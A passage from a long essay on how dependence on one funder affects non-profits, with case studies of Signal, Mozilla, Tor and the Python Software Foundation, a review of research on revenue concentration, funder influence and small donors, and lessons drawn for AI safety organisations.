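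Small donors have had little influence on the priorities of Wikimedia or Signal. Most of Wikimedia's money comes without conditions, so its managers can expand into work that few readers have heard of. That freedom led to the grants that annoyed people in 2022. Signal's users have a clearer idea of what they are paying for, because Signal does only one thing.

Whittaker and Lund hope that small donations will keep Signal accountable to its users. Users can stop giving or delete the app, and experts among them can check its privacy promises against the public code. But they lack the power Wikipedia's editors have to make management change a plan. If Acton and Whittaker made a decision that most users hated, there would be nobody in Joe Roe's role to write up their objections, and users would have no reason to expect an answer within a week.

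Like Signal, most AI safety organisations need scarce technical staff whom rich companies also want to hire, and many began with one patron. Signal's pay and benefits came to about $376,000 per employee in 2024. But most AI safety organisations don't have Signal's large user base. An evaluator such as METR has a few dozen important readers, most of them in companies and governments, so it can't show a donation banner to millions of people. Epoch's charts reach a wide public, but often through newspapers, where Epoch can't ask readers for donations directly.

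LessWrong is the closest thing the field has to Wikipedia. Unpaid contributors write most of it, and Lightcone can ask readers for money on the site. If its best writers organised, they could probably pressure Lightcone into making changes, much as the editors did with the Foundation. PauseAI's volunteers could do the same.

Signal's donors have paid more than half of its costs in most years since 2019, but one man still chooses all of its directors. An AI safety organisation can check whether its own bylaws give one person this power, even if it has too few readers to raise much from small donors. A founder who pays most of the bills in the first years may reasonably want to choose the board, but the organisation can agree at the start that this right will end on a certain date or once other donors supply half the income.

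## How Mozilla, Tor and Python have dealt with dependence on one payer

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has about 200 million users a month, but it gets most of its income from its biggest competitor, Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. The Tor Project, whose free software hides its users' identities and locations, long relied mainly on US government grants. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language Python, had never taken government money, and in 2025 it turned down the first government grant it was offered.

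### How much of Mozilla's income comes from Google

The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which builds Firefox. In May 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the American government's case against Google's search monopoly. According to PYMNTS, he said that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. Google therefore supplied about 77% of Mozilla's revenue (0.90 × 0.85). Mozilla's effective number of payers was at most 1/0.765², or about 1.7, close to the figure for the typical Good Ventures grantee Todd described.

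Gifts do little to reduce Mozilla's dependence on Google. According to Mozilla, its foundation received $7.8 million in 2023 from the public, other foundations and governments, and $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla entities. If Google accounted for the same share of those royalties as of Mozilla's overall revenue, more than half of the combined $26.4 million came from Google. Mozilla's users could give much more. If 200 million of them gave an average of 22 cents, as Wikipedia's readers do, they would give $44 million.

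Google is a customer, and what it buys is searches, so the income also depends on how many people use Firefox. Muhlheim told the court that losing the payments could start a "downward spiral", in which Mozilla has less to spend on the browser, people leave, and their searches stop earning money. Suppose Mozilla loses 20% of its income, and every 1% cut in its budget eventually drives away enough users to cost it another 0.5%. The losses then add up roughly as follows:

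total loss ≈ 20% × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + …) = 20% / (1 − 0.5) = 40%

A charity that loses a donor who provided 20% of its income usually loses only that 20%. If every 1% cut in Mozilla's spending reduced its income by another 1% or more, the decline would not stop by itself. These percentages are invented, but they show why Muhlheim called the prospect "very frightening". According to PPC Land, he also warned that Mozilla might have to reduce its support for Gecko, the software that turns a website's code into the page a user sees. Gecko's only two major rivals belong to Google and Apple.

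### The search case and its appeal

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google had paid browser makers and phone manufacturers to make it their exclusive default search engine (American Antitrust Institute, 2026). Banning the payments, the obvious remedy, would have hurt Mozilla much more than Google.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome and instead banned its exclusive contracts for six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google may still pay to be the default search engine. Mehta reasoned that without the payments, some companies would keep Google as the default anyway, leaving it with both the searches and the money, while others would switch to a worse search engine that was allowed to pay them.

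Both sides have appealed. Google gave notice in January 2026, and in July the Justice Department and the states asked the appeals court to consider banning the payments after all (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). Mozilla filed a brief against a ban in August, saying that it might have to leave the browser market. It cited its own research suggesting that its revenue would fall sharply if Microsoft's Bing replaced Google as the default (TechCentral.ie, *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’*, 2026). The court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027, so Mozilla can't yet know whether the payments that provide about three quarters of its income will remain legal.

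### Did the money change Mozilla's priorities?

The clearest sign that it did is Mozilla's position in this case. Mozilla says it wants an open and competitive internet, yet it has argued that a court should let a monopolist keep paying to be the default search engine. MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) summarises Mozilla's view that Mehta's remedies had "effectively redressed" the harm to competition. The American Antitrust Institute, which also wants competition, reached the opposite conclusion about the payments. Google has benefited from Mozilla's support. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, complained that the court had discounted "compelling testimony" from Mozilla and Apple that they chose Google for its quality.

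Mozilla's brief is weak evidence of what it would think if it didn't depend on these payments, because an organisation that gets 77% of its income from them could hardly have argued for banning them. Mozilla may well be sincere, though. A ban meant to help competition would undermine that aim if it killed the only major browser engine outside Google and Apple, and Mozilla took no position on the other issues in the appeal.

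Steady money can also make an organisation complacent. After the 2024 ruling, Fortune (2024) noted that critics might say Mozilla had not done enough with Google's money to set Firefox apart. By September 2026, Firefox had 2.8% of global browser use and Chrome 66%. Firefox's small share does not prove complacency, because people tend to keep the browser they already have, and Google and Microsoft can promote their own browsers.

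Mozilla has repeatedly made decisions about Firefox that Google would not have asked for. When Google changed the rules for browser extensions, Mozilla kept supporting Manifest V2, the old system that many ad blockers rely on, according to Playtech's *Firefox își schimbă designul și vrea să recâștige utilizatorii Chrome*. Google depends on advertising revenue, so this is the best evidence that its payments don't buy Mozilla's obedience. The decision also made commercial sense for Mozilla, which says that Google's change led some people to consider Firefox again. In August 2026 Firefox added the search engine Startpage as a built-in choice in five European countries (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). That is a smaller act of independence, because an additional choice costs Google far less than losing its place as the default would.

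From 2014 to 2017, Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine, in what it describes as an effort to support competition in search. Users thought Yahoo's results were poor. Some switched back to Google and others stopped using Firefox. So Mozilla could refuse its main payer when another was available, but it was still selling the default search position.

On this evidence, Google's money has influenced what Mozilla says about search payments much more than how it builds Firefox.

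On 13 October 2026 Mozilla launched a new product, Firefox Enterprise, a subscription that lets companies control how their staff use the browser, including which AI services they can reach. It is first seeking customers in France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, where governments and firms worry about relying on American technology. Observer's *Mozilla CEO Anthony Enzor-DeMeo Wants to Challenge Chrome* (2026) found encouraging early interest, including trials at a French ministry and a health research institution, but not yet a large base of paying customers. Mozilla has not published a revenue target. To reduce Google's share of its revenue to 50% without losing any of Google's money, Mozilla would need new income equal to 53% of its present revenue.

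### Tor's move away from US government money

As of 2015, the American government typically supplied 80% to 90% of Tor's yearly funding, according to *With US government as top donor, Tor Project looks to crowdfunding* (2015). This was awkward for a project whose users want to hide from governments. Tor launched its first crowdfunding campaign that November, hoping for more donors and more freedom in how it spent the money.

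| Year to June | US government | Individuals | Foundations | Companies | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38.2% | 36.2% | 16.2% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 2022 | 53.5% | 28.5% | 6.4% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 35.1% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 21.6% | 7.6% |

The government's share has not fallen steadily. Tor said in *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2020-2021 Financials* that the 2021 share was down 15% on the year before, apparently meaning percentage points, and warned that it would rise again because of when new projects began. It then rose to more than half. Even so, if the whole government counts as one payer, the upper limit on Tor's effective number of payers rose from about 1.4 in 2015, assuming a government share of 85%, to 8.1 in 2024.

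Companies and foundations, not small donors, accounted for the latest fall in the government's share of Tor's income. In 2021 individuals gave nearly as much as the government, but by 2024 their share had dropped by more than half. The company figure for 2024 includes some non-profits, as well as membership fees from firms such as DuckDuckGo and Proton. Tor attributed its progress to investment in fundraising, including new staff. It spent about $440,000 on fundraising in 2024, or 6% of its budget. Individuals gave $1.1 million that year in one-time and monthly gifts, including gifts in ten cryptocurrencies.

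### What each kind of money let Tor do

Government grants pay for agreed projects. The State Department's human rights bureau gave Tor $2.1 million in the year to June 2024, which was 29% of its revenue. The projects included a tool to protect all the internet traffic on an Android phone, a more secure rewrite of Tor's core software and better access for people in China, Hong Kong and Tibet. Sweden's aid agency paid for user research, training and translation. Because Tor receives federal money, its accounts must also include a separate audit of whether it followed the government's rules.

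Tor says that it designs and controls these projects itself, in response to funding opportunities. That is plausible for the rewrite, which helps every user, but the opportunities influence which work comes first. One grant paid Tor to help people get around the blocking of news sites run by the US Agency for Global Media, the government's foreign broadcaster. Tor had good reason to want that too, but its $5 donors probably wouldn't have ranked it near the top of their priorities.

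Gifts from individuals come with no such conditions. The Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials* says Tor uses them to respond when a government suddenly blocks Tor, to change its software more quickly and to build reserves. A country may block Tor long before an agency could approve a grant to respond. Some foundations also give without conditions, while others pay for specific projects. Government grants and money for an annual conference, which were tied to particular work, made up 44% of Tor's 2024 revenue. The 16% from individuals had no conditions, and the remaining 40% was a mixture of both kinds of money.

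US funding for internet freedom was "effectively gutted" in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Forget big donors*, and the main grant-making office issued no money that year. The Open Technology Fund, which had given Tor $340,681 in the year to June 2024, lost its own government grant and went to court to save it. Tor's records list four American funders in that same year to June 2024, but all four depended on decisions in Washington, much as ten donors may depend on one company's shares.

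If Tor had lost all its US government funding in 2024, it would have lost $2.6 million. If that funding had made up 85% of the same income, the loss would have been $6.2 million. To replace even the $2.6 million, individuals would have had to give more than three times what they gave that year, although Tor could also have dropped the projects that the grants paid for.

In August 2026 Tor helped run a crowdfunding round that raised over $200,000 for privacy projects. Organisations supplied most of the money and small donors decided where it went, as in the quadratic funding rounds described earlier. The total was less than a tenth of what Tor alone received from the US government in 2024.

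### The grant that Python's foundation refused

In January 2025 the Python Software Foundation applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. It was the Python foundation's first application for government money, and its small team found the process hard, according to the full statement reposted in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* (Pam, 2025). The money was for protecting PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python packages and to which criminals sometimes upload malicious ones. The Python foundation wanted a tool that would automatically check every upload for abilities common in known malware, and other languages' libraries could have adapted it.

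NSF reviewers recommended the project for $1.5 million over two years. Willison noted in a post about the decision that the foundation's yearly budget was less than $6 million. The grant would therefore have added at least 12.5% to the budget in each of the two years.

The agreement required the foundation to affirm that it did not and would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) while the grant lasted. This applied to all the foundation's work, including work paid for by others. According to Particle.news' *Python Foundation Declines $1.5 Million NSF Grant Over Anti-DEI Contract Terms*, the NSF could also reclaim money already paid if the foundation broke the rule.

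The Python Software Foundation's stated mission includes supporting "a diverse and international community of Python programmers". *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, its notice to that community, said the foundation couldn't agree to the statement. The foundation had first asked its contacts at the NSF to clarify the terms and studied the case of The Carpentries, a group that teaches computing skills to researchers. *Python plan to boost software security foiled by Trump admin’s anti-DEI rules* reports that The Carpentries had withdrawn its own proposal after officials flagged a plan to retain underrepresented students. The foundation's board then voted unanimously to withdraw its proposal.

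Values were enough to explain the vote, but there was also a financial argument for it. If the foundation had spent the whole $1.5 million and the NSF had then demanded it back, the foundation would have had to find at least a quarter of its annual budget from other sources, in effect paying for the security project itself. The foundation could read about this risk in the agreement, whereas FTX's grantees learned of a similar one only after they had accepted the money.

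### What it would take to replace the grant

The refusal drew attention to the foundation and led it to ask its community for support. But replacing $750,000 a year with small gifts is difficult. It would take 7,500 people giving $100 each, or about 68,000 giving Wikipedia's average of $11. Only 146 people would be needed if they gave $5,150 each, the average per donor in MIRI's 2025 appeal, but few programmers give that much to the people who maintain their tools.

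Donations made out of sympathy also fall off. Suppose 7,500 people had given $100 each in the weeks after the announcement and half of them had given the same amount a year later. The foundation would have received $750,000 and then $375,000, a quarter less than the grant's total. At the same rate of repeat giving, it would have needed 10,000 initial donors to match the grant.

On the other hand, such gifts would probably have been worth more to the foundation per dollar than the grant. It could have spent them on security, conferences or salaries, and nobody could have demanded them back over an unrelated programme. The grant would have paid for one new project, so refusing it put no existing work at risk. PyPI's users lost the most. They would have been safer with the new checks and had no vote on the decision.

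### Why some money is easier to refuse

An organisation's dependence on a payer is a poor guide to what the payer demands. The Python Software Foundation faced the harshest conditions from a payer that had never given it anything. Mozilla depends on Google's money, but Google leaves it free to build a browser that blocks Google's advertisements.

| | Payer's share of income | Main condition | What refusing would cost |
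|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and Google | About 77% | Google is the default search engine | Most of the money for Firefox, less what another search engine would pay |
| Tor and the US government | 35% in 2024 | Tor spends the money on agreed projects | Those projects and some of the staff who work on them |
| Python Software Foundation and the NSF | None | No DEI programmes anywhere in the foundation | A project that had not started |

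The ability to refuse depends mostly on what would happen next. If a payer supplies a share s of an organisation's income, and the organisation could replace or save a fraction r of that money, refusing leaves a hole of

s × (1 − r)

in its budget. Mozilla's r is low, because Google's money pays for the browser in general and Bing would pay much less. If it could replace half, it would still lose 38% of its income. For the Python Software Foundation r was 1, because the cost of the project disappeared along with the grant. Tor falls somewhere in between. It can cancel a project, but the engineers on that project may also maintain the software everyone uses.

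Restricted grants are therefore less of a threat to independence than they first appear, because an organisation that loses one can drop the work it paid for. Unrestricted money is more useful, but it gradually pays for things the organisation can't do without, and nobody can identify which part of Firefox Google's payments cover. The danger is greatest when a payer adds conditions after the organisation has come to depend on the money. If the Python Software Foundation had accepted the grant without the DEI clause and hired three engineers, and the NSF had added the clause at renewal, the board would have had to compromise its principles or lay off staff.

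The easiest time to refuse money is therefore before it is in the budget. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, so it has never had to make cuts in order to refuse it. An organisation that already depends on one payer can instead keep enough unrestricted money in reserve to pay its staff while it looks for another. If a $1 million project grant funds three employees at $150,000 a year each, a reserve of $225,000 would cover their salaries for six months. Small donors could plausibly supply that, even if they could never replace the grant.

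## What research on non-profits finds about concentrated funding

Much of the research on how funders influence organisations builds on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organisations yield to whoever controls the resources they need. How far an organisation yields depends on how badly it needs the resource, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and whether anyone else could supply it.

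The theory predicts that an organisation with one large donor will comply with a donor's demands more often than a similar organisation with ten. It will comply most readily on things the donor can see, because a donor can't punish disobedience it never notices. The theory also predicts that the organisation will seek other donors to reduce its dependence, or try to keep the donor it has, for example by offering a seat on the board.

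Mozilla fits these predictions only partly. It defended Google's search payments in court, but it also kept supporting ad blockers, which cost Google money. Pfeffer and Salancik could reasonably answer that Google also depends on Mozilla, since Google wants Firefox users' searches and Microsoft would pay for them too. But a theory that can explain both obedience and defiance is hard to test on one organisation. A proper test needs many organisations with different mixes of income, and the studies that include them mostly measure financial health rather than obedience to funders.

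### Survival and growth

Two teams combined the existing studies in 2019 and reached different conclusions about whether non-profits with more varied income are financially safer. Hung and Hager pooled 40 studies and found that varied income was associated with slightly better financial health. Lu, Lin and Wang pooled 23 and found almost no effect on the risk of financial trouble. They also found that concentrated income was associated with greater financial capacity, meaning the resources to seize an opportunity or cope with a surprise.

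Hung and Hager later explained their findings to people who run non-profits in a Nonprofit Quarterly article, *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. They thought the arguments for and against diversifying revenue were about equally strong. A second source of income helps if the first one fails, but it needs its own staff, skills and software. It can also displace income from the first. In one of their examples, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, feels that he has done his part, and ignores an appeal to which he might have given $150.

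These results say less about large donors than they seem to. Researchers usually measure concentration with the same sum of squares as the effective number of donors, but they apply it to types of income, such as donations, government money, fees and investments. The two methods can give opposite answers:

| Where the income comes from | Effective number of income types | Effective number of donors |
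|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people who give equal amounts | 1 | 2,000 |
| One foundation and one government agency, half each | 2 | 2 |
| One foundation gives 80% and four others 5% each | 1 | 1.5 |

The usual measure of concentration is based on types of income, such as donations, fees and government contracts. Two organisations funded entirely by donations both get the maximum score, even if one has 2,000 small donors and the other gets 80% of its money from a single foundation. Replacing Good Ventures with several other foundations would not change the score. The meta-analyses therefore can't show whether an AI safety organisation should worry about its largest donor, only whether it should add fees or government contracts to its donations.

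The same limit applies to the studies in which concentrated income is associated with faster growth. Von Schnurbein and Fritz (2017), in *Benefits and Drivers of Nonprofit Revenue Concentration*, compared the 2005 and 2012 accounts of 191 Swiss charities. They scored each charity's mix of income from 0, for a single type, to 1, for an even split among four types. Charities with more mixed income in 2005 tended to grow more slowly over the next seven years, after controlling for size, age and the share of money spent on projects. The coefficient was −0.323 on the logarithm of growth, with a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about one time in 26 if there were no real effect.

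To put that in ordinary terms, take the median charity, whose revenue grew by 33% over the seven years. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.234. A charity one standard deviation more diversified would have grown by a factor of

1.334 × e^(−0.323 × 0.234) ≈ 1.24

or 24% instead of 33%. That is a noticeable difference, but the data have two weaknesses. The 2004 tsunami had brought in exceptional gifts in 2005, and von Schnurbein and Fritz had to cut the recorded donations of the international charities by 56% to correct for this. They also needed accounts from both years, so a charity that lost its main payer in 2008 and closed could not appear in the sample. Concentrated funding will look better than it is if the charities that it ruined are missing.

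American research on very large non-profits has this problem in a stronger form. Bridgespan's *Nonprofit Organizations Achieve Significant Scale by Focusing on Concentration, Not Diversification* (2024) covers 297 non-profits that had reached $50 million a year. Over 90% of them got at least 60% of their revenue from one category, such as government or corporate money. Bridgespan, a consultancy for non-profits, took this as a reason for non-profits to concentrate on one or two categories, but it had studied only organisations that succeeded.

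Its next study, *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025), further undermines the argument. In a random sample of 175 non-profits in civil rights, the environment and youth services, 74% got at least half their revenue from one category of funding, as did 87% of those with good enough records to tell. The study found no link between an organisation's size and its reliance on one category. If small non-profits concentrate their income almost as much as large ones do, concentration can't explain why the large ones grew large. Kelley and colleagues still recommend concentration, but add that an organisation that depends on foundation grants should seek many foundations rather than a handful. This second recommendation is better advice for an AI safety organisation, though their data on categories can't show whether it works.

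Results also vary by field and country. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* links varied income to worse financial health among 11,335 American organisations between 2003 and 2020. But in a survey of 170 aid and development organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, those with four or more types of income were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. The African organisations often depended on foreign donors who could leave for reasons of their own, so their position is closer to that of Good Ventures' grantees in 2024.

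The type of income a charity relies on may matter more than how many types it has. Among 153 British charities, the 50 that had closed by 2015 had been getting about 60% of their income from grants, compared with less than 25% for the survivors. Once the analysis took account of grants and donations separately, concentration no longer predicted which charities closed. Charities that got a larger share of their income from donations were more likely to survive, provided the donations were steady from year to year. This is encouraging for anyone trying to build a base of small donors. But the sample was small, the closures had all been reported in the news, and many of the grants came from a government that was cutting its budget.

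Organisations also find it hard to change their main type of income. About 82% of the Swiss charities had the same main type in 2012 as in 2005. Lightcone was unusual in switching from foundations to individuals within two years, and it already had many supporters among the users of its website.

Von Schnurbein and Fritz cite Kingma, who pointed out in 1993 that a non-profit also has to consider whether its sources of income rise and fall together. Ten donors who all hold Anthropic stock are an extreme example of sources that do.

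### Why financial health is not independence

Suppose a foundation promises a think tank $5 million a year for five years. The think tank grows, builds up a reserve and is in no danger of closing, so it would count as a success for concentrated funding in any of these studies. It would still count as one if it dropped a report because the foundation disliked it, since that wouldn't change its accounts.

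Measuring success by revenue growth can also make a good decision look like a mistake. The Python Software Foundation gave up revenue when it refused a $1.5 million government grant, but the refusal protected its independence.

Hung and Hager treat autonomy as a separate argument for varied income, and they see the danger mainly in the conditions attached to the money. In Nonprofit Quarterly they contrast a mental health provider that has little freedom because it depends on government contracts with the American Civil Liberties Union, which had a great deal of freedom after a surge in donations. They leave open whether having many funders is better than having one. An organisation with five funders who each want a different report may have less time for its own ideas than an organisation with one undemanding funder.

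To measure independence directly, researchers would have to count things like refused grants, delayed reports and criticism of funders. These counts would mislead, because the most obedient organisations work out what the funder wants and propose nothing else, so they never get into a dispute. Historians can sometimes see this happening in letters and minutes, which is why the best evidence on priorities comes from a few well-documented cases rather than large samples.

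### Foundations and the civil rights movement

The best known of these cases concerns the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century. In the 1910s and 1920s it campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. After 1930 it turned to segregated education, and that campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

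Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the NAACP's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service (usually called the Garland Fund), used its financial leverage at a critical moment to move the organisation's agenda from racial violence to education. She calls this process "movement capture" and warns activists that funders' ideas of what a movement should do often differ from the movement's own.

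The case fits resource dependence theory well. The NAACP needed money for expensive lawsuits, few foundations would pay for them, and the Garland Fund could give its money to someone else. The fund had no obvious wish to weaken the movement. Its directors were radicals who thought they had a better plan, so this kind of capture doesn't require a hostile or cynical donor. It doesn't require much money either. In 1930 the fund promised $100,000 for the legal campaign, but the stock market crash had damaged its finances. The NAACP received only a fraction of the money, and the plan had changed by then.

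The fund probably did not decide the matter alone. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the 1920s, was also a director of the Garland Fund, so donor and grantee were not fully separate. The NAACP also had its own reasons to look for a new approach. Its anti-lynching bill had failed in the Senate in 1922, and recorded lynchings fell from more than fifty that year to about ten in 1929. Even so, it campaigned for another anti-lynching bill in the 1930s. The fund may have strengthened one side of an argument already under way inside the organisation.

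Evidence that a donor influenced an agenda does not by itself show harm. If the donor did change the agenda, the result was *Brown*, one of the most celebrated legal victories in American history. That doesn't refute Francis, whose point is about who chose the agenda, and nobody knows what the same effort against racial violence would have achieved. Coefficient's early support for AI safety research also moved people towards problems they might not have chosen, and most of its grantees are glad of it.

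In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the later civil rights movement as a whole. They compared the timing of foundation grants and protests from the 1950s onwards and found that the protests came first. Foundations reacted to a movement that black churches, colleges and local groups had already built, and they gave mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff. Jenkins and Eckert described the effect as channelling, meaning that the money helped some kinds of organisation grow much faster than others but didn't start the movement or buy its leaders.

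Herbert Haines found a related pattern two years earlier, in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*. As radical groups became more prominent between 1957 and 1970, moderate ones received much more outside money. Donors alarmed by the radicals seem to have looked for more acceptable groups to support. If AI safety funding works the same way, PauseAI's protests could be increasing donations to think tanks that would never join them.

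Channelling is hard to distinguish from ordinary selection. A foundation that prefers lawsuits to marches will fund lawyers, who may have wanted to bring those lawsuits anyway. The same difficulty applies to the worry that gifts from AI company employees will favour the industry's milder critics. To detect channelling, outsiders have to look at the groups that got no money, and few of those leave any records. Most of the evidence about the effects of the Good Ventures cuts comes from organisations, such as Lightcone, that survived the cuts and complained about them.

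Small donors can also steer an organisation, but they seem to do it less deliberately. Chuck Collins, a researcher at the Institute for Policy Studies who has also worked as a fundraiser, told journalists that large donors are more likely than small ones to want to choose the purpose of their gift (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). He spoke from experience and gave no data, but AI Safety Camp's rule that only larger donors could choose an area of work fits his claim.

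### What sponsorship does to findings

Medicine has much better evidence on whether a funder can change the results of research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug or device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

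Obviously poor methods don't explain the bias, since the sponsored studies were about as sound as the rest by the usual checks, and their doctors and patients were less likely to know who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also influence a result before the study starts, by testing its drug against a weak competitor or at a favourable dose, and afterwards by not publishing a disappointing result. All of this can happen without a scientist falsifying anything.

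Paul Ridker and Jose Torres compared trials by type of funder in *Reported Outcomes in Major Cardiovascular Clinical Trials* (2006). Of the trials funded only by companies, 67% favoured the newer treatment, compared with 49% of those funded only by non-profits and 57% of those funded by both. Adding a funder with no stake in the product may therefore reduce the bias without removing it, although companies and charities also choose different treatments to test, which could explain part of the gap.

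These figures apply most directly to an AI company that pays for an assessment of its own model, as Anthropic plans to do through Accenture. Like a drug company, the AI company earns more if the result is good, decides what the evaluators can see, and can hire someone else next time.

A philanthropic donor usually doesn't have a drug company's stake in the results or control over the research. Good Ventures, for example, doesn't sell an AI model, design Redwood's experiments or own the data. Even if its shares in Anthropic give it an interest in the results, as Kevin Bass alleged about METR, that interest is much weaker than a manufacturer's in a trial of its only new drug. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 1.34 figure from medicine to a think tank with a rich patron.

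Donors with no profits to protect can still have beliefs to protect. A foundation that has spent ten years saying that advanced AI is dangerous might be slow to renew the grant of a researcher who keeps finding that it isn't. Medical research gives no estimate of this effect, because the Cochrane review compared manufacturer-funded studies with all others and so counted charity-funded studies as neutral. It does suggest that if donors influence findings in AI safety, they probably do so through the choice of questions and people, which checking the arithmetic in a finished report would not reveal.

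Medical journals responded to the problem partly by requiring researchers to register a trial and its main measure of success before enrolling patients. An AI evaluator could similarly publish its tests and its threshold for concern before seeing a model's results. This would protect its findings regardless of who paid for them and would cost far less than replacing a large donor.

### Are small donors more extreme?

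An organisation that turns from a foundation to many small donors may become subject to those donors' preferences instead. Most research on this concerns American political campaigns, where disclosure laws let scholars study who gives.

Seth Hill and Gregory Huber combined survey answers with voting and donation records in *Representativeness and Motivations of the Contemporary Donorate* (2017). They found that political donors in both parties held more extreme views than other supporters, including those who vote in primaries. Donors also seemed to give more readily when they thought a great deal depended on the result.

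That doesn't show that small donors are worse than large ones, and the most extensive data suggest the opposite. In *Small Campaign Donors* (2022), Laurent Bouton, Julia Cagé and colleagues examined 340 million contributions made between 2005 and 2020, including very small gifts, which online platforms must report individually. Ideologically extreme candidates attracted more money from both kinds of donor, but the effect was weaker among small donors. The small donors also included more women and more people from ethnic minorities. This evidence suggests that replacing rich donors with thousands of ordinary ones would not pull a campaign further from the centre.

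Small donors responded more strongly to television advertising, which supports the worry that an organisation that relies on small gifts will put more effort into whatever catches people's attention. Fundraisers act as if attention-grabbing appeals raise more money. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 political emails from the 2020 election for *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails* (2023). The typical sender used sensational subject lines or similar pressure in 37% of its emails, and deception, such as pretending to continue an earlier conversation, in 5%. The researchers also found misleading claims about matching gifts.

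Campaigns copy each other, so a tactic can be common without working. Better evidence comes from *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (2004), an experiment in which Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick varied the letters sent out by an American abortion rights group. A letter warning that hostile laws might pass brought in more donations. A letter about the chance to pass better laws did not, though it persuaded more people to sign a postcard to the president. Wikipedia's editors objected to the same technique when they complained that the banners worried readers.

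A group that warns about AI may be sincere in its alarm and even correct, so the finding isn't a reason to avoid frightening appeals altogether. The risk is that if a message about extinction raises twice as much as one about better safety standards, staff will be tempted to send the extinction message more often, whatever they think is more likely or more useful.

Adam Seth Levine showed in *American Insecurity* (2015) that appeals about people's own economic troubles, such as losing a job or health insurance, can make them less willing to give by reminding them that they may soon need the money. A campaign that tells people AI will take their jobs could therefore persuade them but make them less likely to donate.
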